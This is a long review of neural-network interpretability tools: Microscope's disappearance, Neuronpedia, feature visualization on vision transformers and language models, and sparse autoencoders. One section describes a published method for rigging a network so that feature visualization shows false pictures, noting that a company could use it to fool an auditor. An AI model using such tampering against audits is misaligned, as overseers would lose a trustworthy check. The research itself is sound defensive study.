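With Microscope, researchers could look up a neuron in seconds instead of spending minutes making a new picture. They could also link to the neuron, so a reader who doubted that 4c:447 was a car detector could check. The site removed confusion about which of several versions of InceptionV1 a paper covered. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, OpenAI said that the site's main value lay in "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over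 the long term.

In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis dated 29 August 2025, Bocini described OpenAI's original Microscope site as unavailable and called this a critical gap in reproducibility. When and why OpenAI took the site down is unknown.

Schubert, Petrov and Carter did most of the work on the site, with help from Cammarata, Goh and Olah. By 2025 all of them except perhaps Schubert had turned to language models. OpenAI had planned to add more models and techniques within months of the launch. It apparently did add CLIP, since Bocini set out to recreate that part of the site.

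Technical obsolescence is a poor explanation for Microscope's closure. The site displayed finished pictures of particular networks, and those pictures stayed accurate when researchers began to use transformers. Keeping them online would also have cost far less than computing them did. The site may have closed because few people still visited it or because nobody at OpenAI was still responsible for it.

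### Activation atlases and weight notebooks

The state of the other tools is harder to establish. The article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* is still online with its finished atlases, but there is no known separate maintenance record for the code. Atlas software draws each cell with feature visualization, so it needs a working version of Lucid or a replacement. After Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, building a new atlas probably required repairing the feature visualization code first.

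Carter and Olah, two of the article's five authors, had turned to language models. It is unclear whether any of the five kept the code working.

In 2021, Voss and her colleagues wrote notebooks for visualizing weights. Olah and colleagues linked from the thread's opening essay to "weight explorer" pages for individual InceptionV1 neurons. Those pages were in Google's cloud storage, not on Distill's own site, so a copy of the essay, such as the one on a Princeton course website, doesn't necessarily preserve the evidence it links to. It is not known whether the notebooks still run or the pages still open.

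Elhage and colleagues kept the practice of reading a network's weights when they studied attention heads in transformers. They did not need feature visualizations to label the results, because their tables referred to tokens, which people can read.

### From photographs to passages of text

Dataset examples needed the least adaptation. A researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text, records a unit's activation at every token, and keeps the passages where it is highest, with the relevant words highlighted. *A Practical Review* describes displaying a neuron's activations across a text as a common way to identify its function, and cites Anthropic's work as an example.

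The technique may not have come to language research directly from vision, since language researchers had linked single neurons to sentiment before Olah's team began working on language models. It is also simple enough that several groups could have thought of it independently.

The text version has the same weakness as the photographs, because a few striking examples can suggest a broader or neater meaning than the unit has. But text is easier to test. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, a post about the language model GPT-2 on the forum LessWrong, describes a direction in the model's activations that seemed to stand for "red". The sentence "My favorite color is crimson" also activated it, though slightly less. A similar test with photographs might require finding or rendering a new picture. A search for single neurons that stood for "red" gave terrible results, the same problem with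 polysemantic neurons that the circuits researchers had met in InceptionV1.

Dataset examples carried over to text more easily than feature visualization did because they require only running the model and ranking the results, which works with any architecture and any kind of input. Feature visualization also requires adjusting the input in small steps, which is harder with text. Obsolescence is a reasonable explanation for the lack of optimized pictures in language model research, but it does not explain why the software for image models decayed.

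### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin created in 2023, is the nearest equivalent of Microscope for language models. Each feature has its own page, which shows the text that activates the feature most and the next words that the feature makes more likely. As with Microscope, researchers can link to a feature's page so that readers can check their claims about it.

Neuronpedia also lets visitors type in new text to see whether a feature responds, or strengthen a feature to see how the model's answers change. Visitors couldn't run such experiments on neurons in Microscope, which only displayed pictures that OpenAI had computed in advance.

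Neuronpedia is also much larger. It holds over five terabytes of data, and visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions. Most entries come from sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and relatively few are individual neurons. In 2026 every model it listed was a language model. Some could also accept images, but none was an image classifier such as InceptionV1.

Lin's funders include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all contributed material to the site, a public browser for language models. At some point in the same years, OpenAI let its own browser for vision models lapse.

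This contrast is among the better evidence that attention affected which tools were kept. A linkable page for every unit was still as useful as before, and companies and charities supported such pages for the models they cared about. Nobody with similar resources maintained a vision version, but Neuronpedia's success does not show that they would have found one worthless.

### Garcon and PySvelte

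Anthropic's team built new tools for transformers instead of adapting Lucid. It introduced two of them, Garcon and PySvelte, on the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, alongside its first paper. Garcon is a system for studying the internals of large models. PySvelte connects Python, which most researchers use for analysis, to interactive diagrams on web pages.

Outsiders could reuse PySvelte, the diagram software, because Anthropic published its code. Anthropic only described Garcon, the system for large models, so outsiders would have had to build their own version.

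PySvelte continued an interest in interactive diagrams from the Distill years. Garcon met a newer need for the specialized software that large language models required. In 2021, the people who knew most about building interpretability tools for vision were working on tools for language. Prisma, Joseph's toolkit for vision transformers, came later.

### Rebuilding the neuron browsers

Bocini needed to compare neurons in CLIP for his thesis, so he rebuilt the part of Microscope that had covered them. His version covers one layer of 2,560 neurons. For each neuron, it shows up to 100 ImageNet photographs, a map of where the neuron responds, and one optimized image made with Lucid. He published it as an aid to checking his results, not as the thesis's main contribution.

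The pictures show that Lucid could still produce images from a convolutional network in 2025, although not all of them are easy to read. Bocini also made images with DeepDream, an older method. The people he tested recognized none of the DeepDream images for a neuron that responds to photographs of Donald Trump.

In the summer of 2026, Akanksha Devkar published a browser for 5,804 neurons of InceptionV1. For each neuron, it shows an optimized image, the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, and crops of the relevant parts of those photographs. The browser covers a little over half of the 10,000 neurons that the circuits researchers counted, probably because it leaves out the narrow intermediate layers inside the network's blocks. Devkar's other published models are small language models.

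Youngjin Shin made a similar, undated website, also called *Feature Visualization*, which reproduces the 2017 article's method for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1. Visitors can compare images optimized for a single neuron, a channel, a whole layer or an output class.

These projects confirm the neglect explanation's prediction that feature visualization, given working code, still produces pictures from the network that the circuits project studied. They also show that one person can rebuild a useful part of Microscope, though nobody has replaced the whole site. Bocini covered a single layer, and Devkar and Shin each covered a single network, while OpenAI launched Microscope with at least eight networks. Better hardware and programming tools may have made the job easier than it was in 2020.

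There seems to be some demand for the rebuilt browsers, but not much. Bocini's image collection, the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, was downloaded 25 times in a month, and Devkar's dataset was downloaded 338 times within weeks of its release. These counts leave out people who only visited the websites. Newcomers still read the Circuits thread and want to make images like the ones in it. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Feature Visualization Learning Journey* presents a student who tried to recreate the images in the opening essay, had trouble because of inexperience with PyTorch, and wrote a guide for others.

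One person could do this work, so technical difficulty is a weak explanation for why larger organizations did not do it for years. Low demand is more plausible, and it fits the small download counts. The neglect may have caused some of that low demand, because a student who finds a broken notebook and a dead website is likely to choose another subject.

### Maintenance and successors

| Tool | Last known maintenance | Availability | Successor |
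|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Release: 19 March 2021. Code change: 6 February 2023 | Archived but downloadable; requires TensorFlow 1 | Lucent; a fork for TensorFlow 2 |
| Lucent | Release: 1 May 2021. Code change: 21 March 2025 | Downloadable; a fork's owner reported that it failed with Colab's default libraries | Forks by individual users |
| OpenAI's CLIP picture code | 21 March 2021 | Public in April 2025; whether it still runs is unknown | Bocini's browser, in part |
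| OpenAI Microscope | Unknown | Offline by August 2025; exact date unknown | Browsers by Bocini, Devkar and Shin, in part; Neuronpedia for language models |
| Activation-atlas code | Unknown | Article online; state of the code unknown | None established |
| Weight notebooks and explorer pages | Unknown | Unknown | No direct software successor established; researchers analyse transformer weights by other means |
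| Dataset examples | Not applicable, since this is a general method | In use | Lists of top-activating text |

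## Does feature visualization still work on transformers?

Feature visualization works on vision transformers with a modified method, but the pictures are clear in only some layers. The original method fails on language models because it changes the input in small steps, and words cannot be changed gradually. A different search procedure, published in 2024, finds text that strongly activates a chosen neuron.

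Feature visualization is the hardest vision tool to carry over to transformers, because it depends on both the network and the kind of input. It already had problems on convolutional networks, where experiments since October 2020 have shown that people learn more about a unit from ordinary photographs than from optimized images.

### Optimized images compared with photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the activations of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant studied some images that activated one channel strongly and others that activated it weakly. These reference images were either photographs or optimized images made with the 2017 method. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more.

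Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with optimized images, and little more than the 50% expected from guessing without any references. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimized images and, when they were right, about 3.7 seconds faster. The optimized images gave people some information about the channels, but less than the photographs did.

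In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew convolutional networks well did no better than the others. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with an optimized image.

Critics had suspected that published feature visualizations came from unusually clear units. To check this, Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked channels with random ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant, and photographs helped more than the visualizations for both.

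Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

They first had to adapt feature visualization to each network, because settings tuned for InceptionV1 did not suit the others. In extreme cases, two units in the same layer needed different settings. Their program therefore chose, for each unit, the number of steps and the weight of the term that rewards variety among the images. Each batch of images took two to 90 minutes to make on a graphics processor.

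Even with this tuning, photographs were more helpful than optimized images in all seven convolutional networks. One was a version of ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network than InceptionV1, trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimized images were substantially more helpful than those of the ordinary version, but still far less helpful than photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the two vision transformers with photographs only, because they had no method they trusted for making optimized images.

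People scored around 80% on most models when the references were photographs, but the task was an easy version in which the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. For two convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested people on less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimized images. People therefore learned much more from both kinds of reference about a unit's extreme responses than about its ordinary behaviour.

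### What the prediction task leaves out

The task may favor photographs for reasons that have little to do with explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues gave the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a participant might conclude that it detects birds. They would still choose correctly in most trials, because a photograph of feathers usually contains a bird. An optimized image of only feathers could correct the mistake without raising the participant's score.

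One of the original reasons for optimizing images was to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears beside the cause. A fair test has to check whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates the unit. Zimmermann and several co-authors studied this causal understanding in 2021 and found that optimized images helped people, but no more than photographs did.

The scores show that optimized images are a poor replacement for photographs. However, these experiments compared the two as alternatives, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had recommended in 2017 using them together. A researcher who already has the photographs might still learn something from an optimized image.

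### How to build a network with misleading visualizations

A clear picture can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualization produced false pictures, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before.

They began with two units in InceptionV1's last layer: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They then trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, because the optimization starts from noise and its images remain easy to tell from photographs throughout. Three more units combine these signals. If k is a large constant, the circuit amounts to

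B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Since E is 1, B is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, the same as the feather unit. During feature visualization E is 0, so C falls to zero and A equals D. The optimizer therefore draws a donut, even though the unit responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph.

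Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make feature visualization produce any pattern they chose, including the Mona Lisa.

They used a different method on ResNet-50, adding units that stay at zero for ordinary images but switch on at the much higher activations that feature visualization reaches. Feature visualization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

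This matters most if a regulator uses feature visualization to audit a company's model, since the company could tamper with the network. Nobody was trying to deceive the researchers who studied InceptionV1, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar problem in an unaltered network.

One study made optimized images for InceptionV1's output classes and compared the activations they produced in each earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. The similarity was scored on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for an optimized cat image as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in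 the last third.

This is strong evidence that images optimized for output classes activate the network in an unusual way, but weaker evidence against the circuits project, which mostly visualized channels in the middle of the network.

### Why these doubts apply to any architecture

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's maximum and minimum generally does little to help predict its other responses. Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1, and both reach their maximum on one image and their minimum on another. On a third image, one unit's activation could be 0.9 and the other's 0.1. Someone who knows only the two extreme images and their activations cannot tell the units apart, and the safest guess for the third image is 0.5 for both. The proof covers neural networks in general, including convolutional networks and transformers. Feature visualization is guaranteed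 to support such predictions only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem is about the worst case, and networks aren't normally trained to confuse researchers. In Borowski's experiment, people used optimized images to predict InceptionV1's responses well above chance. Feature visualization can therefore still provide useful clues, though the theorem rules out a guarantee that they are right. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using it to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They also advised combining it with dataset examples, while noting that other researchers had found ways to manipulate those too.

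Some problems with feature visualization already appear in InceptionV1, the network researchers had tuned the method for, so the switch to transformers cannot have caused them. The switch could still have made those problems worse or added new ones.

### Finding the right layer in a vision transformer

Zimmermann and colleagues got no coherent pictures when they applied the usual method to a vision transformer. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) had more success in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* by maximizing different activations.

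Ghiasi and colleagues mainly studied ViT-B16, which has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The model represents each image patch by 768 numbers for most of the computation. The attention layer turns these into queries, keys and values, which determine what information each patch receives and from which patches. When they optimized images for single queries, keys or values, they got mostly high-frequency noise.

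The feed-forward layer expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function similar to ReLU, and compresses the result back to 768. Ghiasi and colleagues chose one of the 3,072 numbers and maximized its sum over all patches, much as the 2017 method maximizes a channel over all positions. This gave recognizable pictures, with edges and textures in early layers and objects in later ones, as in convolutional networks.

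They suspected that the model packs too many features into the 768 numbers and separates them better in the wider space. They did not test this, but it fits the circuits researchers' finding that neurons in InceptionV1's narrow intermediate layers were also hard to interpret. If they are right, polysemantic units caused the noise, rather than attention.

They also changed the regularization by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting the image by up to 32 pixels, and randomly altering its colours. They added random noise and reduced it to zero by the end. The program applied these changes to eight copies of the image at each of 400 steps, and each picture took at most 90 seconds to make.

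Ghiasi and colleagues judged the optimized images by eye. They put each one beside the ImageNet photographs that most activated the same feature, along with a map of the patches where the feature was active. One optimized image seemed to show gravel. The top photograph for that feature showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the map highlighted the gravel but not the lizard. They repeated the process on 38 different vision transformers.

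The method also worked well on a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer. An image optimized for one feature showed what looked like skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included zombies, skeletons and bloody weapons. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" had reported similarly abstract units in a mostly convolutional CLIP. Feature visualization could therefore still help researchers notice abstract features in transformers.

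But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from experiments on convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues did not test whether the optimized images helped other people predict anything, and they showed the images alongside photographs, which makes it hard to tell how much the images add.

Zimmermann and colleagues objected to the random noise in particular. When they reduced or removed it, the images became unintelligible, and they argued that the procedure was in effect a random search for images that activate the unit. This may go too far, because the program, as Ghiasi and colleagues describe it, still follows the gradient. Averaging over noisy copies also favours patterns that survive small changes, as the random shifts in the original method do. Still, a picture that appears only with one kind of noise needs an independent check.

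### Fixing the strength of each frequency

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues looked for the cause of the noise. They used the 2017 method to make pictures of all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer and measured the strength of each frequency in them. The pictures had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs. The method had not caused this problem in older convolutional networks such as VGG.

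The 2017 method describes an image as a sum of waves and favours the low frequencies, but the program can still strengthen the high ones. Fel and colleagues took away this freedom. Each wave has a magnitude, r, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which determines where its peaks fall. Written as a complex number, the wave is

z = r·exp(iφ)

MACO, a feature visualization method, makes an image by adding waves together. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases. This prevents high-frequency noise from building up. The method can still draw recognizable things because people recognize objects mainly from phase. It also needs only two random changes to the image, cropping and a little added noise.

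Fel and colleagues tested MACO on two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and on ResNetV2, a convolutional network. They made pictures of 500 output classes for each model. Two of their scores measured how closely the pictures resembled real photographs of the class, and MACO did better on both. MACO has a built-in advantage on these scores because it gives every picture the frequencies of an average photograph.

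Their third score is more informative. They ran six other image classifiers on each picture and counted how often each classifier recognized the intended class. The table gives the average over the six.

| Network that produced the pictures | 2017 method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (vision transformer) | 40% | 81% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 38% | 91% |

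The 2017 method did about equally badly on all three networks. ResNetV2 has no attention layers, so attention is probably not the main problem. Fel and colleagues thought the cause was depth, since the original way of favouring low frequencies seems to stop working in very deep networks. Their data are consistent with this, but the older and newer networks also differ in other ways.

### A human test on a vision transformer

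In a further experiment, Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a task that addresses the bird-and-feather problem. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and chose the copy they thought would activate an output unit more. Doing this well requires knowing which part of the picture affects the unit most.

Some participants first saw pictures made with the 2017 method, others saw MACO pictures, and a control group saw none. The tests used units from a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Participants who saw MACO pictures did significantly better than those who saw pictures from the 2017 method, who did not differ significantly from the control group.

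This is the best evidence that feature visualization can help people understand a set of networks that includes a vision transformer. It also counts against the 2017 method, which showed no clear benefit in a test where two of the three networks were convolutional. The vision transformer was significantly harder to understand than either convolutional network.

No group in the experiment saw dataset examples, so the most important comparison is missing. MACO was better than the older method and nothing at all, but it may be worse than a few photographs from the dataset. The units also all came from the output layer, where researchers already know what each unit is for, but circuits researchers needed to understand units in the intermediate layers.

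When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's cropping and noise for FlexiViT, the pictures activated the chosen class more than twice as strongly but looked less like photographs. They acknowledged that a realistic picture can be a poor explanation, and that images with unnatural frequencies may be needed to show what a network responds to, including its mistakes.

### Why words are harder to optimize than pixels

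A pixel can have 256 levels of brightness. If gradient ascent ends on a value between two levels, rounding it changes the brightness by at most 1/510 of the full range, which rarely matters. Gradient ascent can also improve a token's vector in small steps, but text has no values between tokens, so the result will almost never be the vector of a real token.

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a neuron's activation for the vector (x, y) is

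10 − 8(x − 3)² − (y − 2)²

Gradient ascent leads to (3, 2), where the activation is 10, but no token has that vector. The nearest token is "sample", at (2, 2), and its activation is 10 − 8 = 2. The token "instance", at (3, 4), is twice as far away but has an activation of 10 − 4 = 6. Rounding to the nearest token therefore picks the word with the lower activation.

Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens.

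Researchers knew about this problem before the circuits project began. In 2018, Bäuerle and Wexler tried to optimize inputs for BERT by treating the choice of token as continuous, but failed. Poerner and two colleagues had moderate success with smaller language models the same year.

### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used the gradient only to suggest new tokens, then tried the suggestions on the model. They called the result "dreaming" because it involves no pictures. Their method extends a technique for finding prompts that make language models misbehave.

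For a text t, their program maximizes

f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation of the chosen neuron and H(t) measures how surprising the model finds the text, averaged over its tokens. This has the same form as the 2017 objective for images, with a penalty on unnatural text in place of the one on unnatural pictures. A high λ favours fluent text, and a low one favours strong activation. Since the best balance differs between neurons, the program tries eight values at once:

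1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position, use the gradient to estimate which tokens would improve the objective most, and keep the best 512.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by replacing one token with one of these candidates.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text, so that the search does not get stuck.

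In the example above, the program would measure the activations of both "sample" and "instance" and keep "instance", if the gradient had put it among the candidates.

Thompson and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B, a public language model with 12 billion parameters. They looked most closely at a neuron in layer 10, which responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish word "ejemplo". Using the method, they found that the neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. Such texts are rare, so a search through ordinary documents would probably miss them.

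At about the same level of fluency, dreams for this neuron reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text. The strongest activations were about 10.

The method's results varied from run to run. In 60 attempts on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who ran it once might miss the neuron's main trigger. The text that produced the highest activation was close to gibberish. Below an activation of 5, the neuron also responded to many things unrelated to examples. For a neuron in layer 3, the method again produced stronger activations than the dataset did, but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron was for.

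They also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Dreaming activated these directions more strongly than any text in a sample of 100 million tokens, but when they required the dreamed text to be reasonably fluent, the best text in the sample activated the directions slightly more strongly.

Thompson and colleagues did not test whether dreams help people predict a neuron's behaviour, so Borowski's result has no equivalent for text. Their evidence supports a narrower use of dreams, to find unusual triggers that dataset examples miss.

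Computing time also limits the method. One run took about 200 seconds on a graphics processor, and each feature needs its own run, while one pass through a dataset can supply examples for thousands of features. At 200 seconds per run, covering the 50 million entries on Neuronpedia once would take more than 300 years on one processor. Dreaming makes sense for a few neurons that a researcher especially wants to understand.

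### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to develop feature visualization for vision transformers. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) reported that a single framework worked on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They extended it to intermediate layers, which they said earlier work had mostly neglected, although the 2017 article and Ghiasi and colleagues had already visualized them. They also used the method to make adversarial examples, which can expose a network's weaknesses.

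People who need to label many features tend to use photographs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 features that sparse autoencoders had found in three vision transformers. For each feature, they looked at the images that activated it most, the most active patches, and the classes associated with it.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows patches as well as whole photographs because the photographs alone were often uninformative. According to an appendix, features in early layers may respond to a single patch, and someone looking at the whole picture cannot tell which one. The idea came from the highlighted tokens used in language model research. Cropping a photograph to the relevant patch gives researchers some of what they once wanted from optimized images, since it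 can show a bird's feathers without the rest of the bird.

On convolutional networks the 2017 method remains in use on a small scale, as the rebuilt browsers for InceptionV1 show.

### Architecture, input and older problems

Only a few of the failures seem to come from the transformer's architecture. Nobody in these studies got clear pictures of queries, keys and values, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Fel's participants also found the vision transformer harder to understand than two convolutional networks, though one model is a small sample. The noise that spoiled the 2017 method's pictures appeared in newer networks of both kinds, and was about as harmful in the convolutional ResNetV2 as in transformers. Two research groups reduced it by changing the target or the way the program stores the image.

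The problem with tokens comes from the type of input, so it would arise in any network that reads text, whatever its architecture. Thompson and colleagues found a way around it, but their method takes much more computation than collecting dataset examples.

The most serious doubts about feature visualization have existed from the start. Even for InceptionV1, people learned less from optimized images than from photographs, and optimized images show only the extremes of what a unit does. The original settings also needed retuning for other convolutional networks. No one has yet reported an experiment in which people try to predict the responses of a vision transformer's middle layers from photographs, from optimized images, and from both together. Such an experiment would show how much these problems matter on transformers.

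## What did researchers find when they returned to vision models?

Researchers who took methods from language models back to vision found curve detectors that the circuits project had missed in InceptionV1, and similar detectors in a vision transformer. They also found attention heads in CLIP that specialize in places, letters or counting. Most of this work appeared between 2023 and 2025, and much of it used sparse autoencoders, which had become popular through research on language models.

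If researchers could have obtained a result in 2021 but nobody tried, there were still discoveries to make about vision circuits when the circuits group stopped studying them. The group had a better technical reason to stop if the result depended on a method that did not exist yet.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to InceptionV1, the network the circuits project had studied. She trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers: conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The Circuits thread had already catalogued the neurons in these layers, though it could not categorize them all, so she could compare her features with earlier results.

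A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of activations x at one position in an image as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature at this position. Gorton gave each autoencoder two to eight times as many features as its input had neurons. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image and trained on 5 billion activations in total. Most positions show background and produce weak activations, so she sampled the strongly active ones more often.

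Gorton looked for curve detectors using a test from the Circuits thread. She showed InceptionV1 artificial curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each feature responded. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. InceptionV1 detects curves at these orientations with combinations of neurons, which the circuits researchers could not find by studying neurons one at a time.

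The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons. One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it into three main features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with heavier penalties on feature activity. As the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew. The circuits researchers had been unable to classify another neuron, in conv2d1, which turned out to combine several features, including brightness gradients and colour contrast.

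Gorton called her paper "a very early report". She thought her examples were typical but did not try to show this systematically, and she did not say how many new curve detectors there were. To reduce computation, she trained her autoencoders on only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b, layers that process their input through several parallel sets of filters. When she later trained on all the branches of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had studied, so her earlier autoencoders had probably missed features that spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so this problem is less likely to affect the main result.

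*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued the study of the network's branches and gave more examples of features that cross them. It concluded that researchers still lacked an overview of InceptionV1, and proposed labelling the features automatically and building a browser for all of them.

### Was this possible in 2021?

The mathematics was much older than the circuits project. Olshausen and Field published a sparse coding method in 1997 as a possible account of the brain's visual cortex. In March 2021, a month before the last Circuits articles, Yun and three colleagues posted a paper that applied dictionary learning, the same general approach, to transformer language models. The circuits group already had InceptionV1, ImageNet, the artificial curves and feature visualization, and it knew that polysemantic neurons were its main obstacle.

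The group lacked evidence that the approach would work and a tested way to train the autoencoders, both of which later came from language research. Two groups, one of them at Anthropic, reported interpretable features in language models in 2023, and Gorton followed training advice that Anthropic's researchers published in 2024. A similar study of InceptionV1 in 2021 would have been risky and taken more trial and error, but it would not have required a language model.

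Gorton made her feature visualizations with Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, and found that its copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in a normalization step. The difference significantly changed the network's behaviour, so she corrected it and submitted the fix.

### Obstacles in vision transformers

InceptionV1 is a convenient place to try a new method because researchers already know so much about it. Vision transformers are less familiar, and some methods for language models do not fit them. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, described several differences, of which three affect how researchers trace a computation:

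- **Attention in both directions.** In an ordinary vision transformer, a fact can pass from one patch to another and back again in a later layer. A researcher therefore can't assume, as with most language models, that it started at the same position or an earlier one.
- **A single class token.** A language model predicts the next token at every position. An ordinary vision transformer adds one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches. Only this vector reaches the output layer, so there is one prediction to explain for the entire picture. Training does not directly require the patches to hold anything that the output layer can read.
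- **No fixed vocabulary.** Patches have no counterpart to a language model's list of tokens, and ImageNet's classes are a crude substitute.

Only the first difference comes from the transformer itself. The last two hinder language tools but never hindered the older vision tools. InceptionV1 also lacks a vocabulary and makes one prediction per picture, and the circuits researchers worked around this by labelling its neurons with pictures.

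### Reading a prediction from every patch

Joseph's software library, Prisma, includes a version of the logit lens, a technique from language research for reading a model's prediction before it has finished computing. For a vision transformer it works as follows:

1. Run a picture through the model, and record the vector for each patch at a chosen layer.
2. Feed each of these vectors straight into the output layer, as though it were the finished class token. This skips all the layers in between, and the output layer needs no retraining.
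3. Find the ImageNet class with the highest score for each patch.
4. Mark the patch with that class. Prisma draws an emoji for it.
5. Repeat for other layers to see how the predictions change.

Joseph and Nanda tried the lens on a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet. In the final layer, it labelled the patches showing the cat as cat and those showing the toilet as toilet. These labels roughly outlined each object, although the model had only learned to give one label to a whole picture. Earlier in the model, just before the ninth block, the lens labelled the cat as a dog, but one block later the label was cat.

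The readings from earlier layers are less certain. The output layer was trained on class tokens from the final layer, and a middle layer may store the same information in different directions. "Dog" could therefore be a real intermediate prediction or the result of decoding the vector with the wrong decoder. Joseph and Nanda suggested training a separate decoder for each layer and checking whether the results agreed.

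The lens needs only a trained vision transformer and its output layer. Google researchers published the vision transformer in 2020, so anyone with such a model could have made these maps in 2021.

### A head that separates cats from dogs

Prisma also supports activation patching, which copies activations between runs. Joseph and Nanda looked for a small change that would switch a model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie", and found one in head 4 of layer 11.

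Joseph and Nanda patched the weighted sum of information that this head had collected for the class token, before the head wrote it into the residual stream. In the original run, that information came largely from image patches showing the cat's ears and face. Changing this one vector was enough to change the model's answer to Border collie.

The experiment is good evidence that the head affected this decision, because an intervention changed the outcome. It provides little evidence about the head's general role. Joseph and Nanda listed as open problems whether the head has the same effect in other pictures with both cats and dogs, and what the rest of the circuit looks like. The head is also so near the output that it may just pass on a distinction made in earlier layers.

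Activation patching was already in use by 2020, so this result did not require a new technique either, though Prisma made the experiment much easier to run.

### Taking CLIP apart

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took advantage of the transformer's structure. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so CLIP's final description of an image is a sum:

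M = Pz₀ + Σₗ Paₗ + Σₗ Pmₗ

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer l add to it. The matrix P maps these terms into the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so researchers can compare any single term with a written description.

To find out which terms mattered, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over many images, which removes whatever was specific to one image. Replacing all the feed-forward terms at once in three sizes of CLIP lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only one to three percentage points. Replacing the attention terms from every layer except the last four also lowered accuracy only slightly. Most of the direct contribution therefore comes from a few late layers, but the earlier layers still matter because the last four depend on what they compute.

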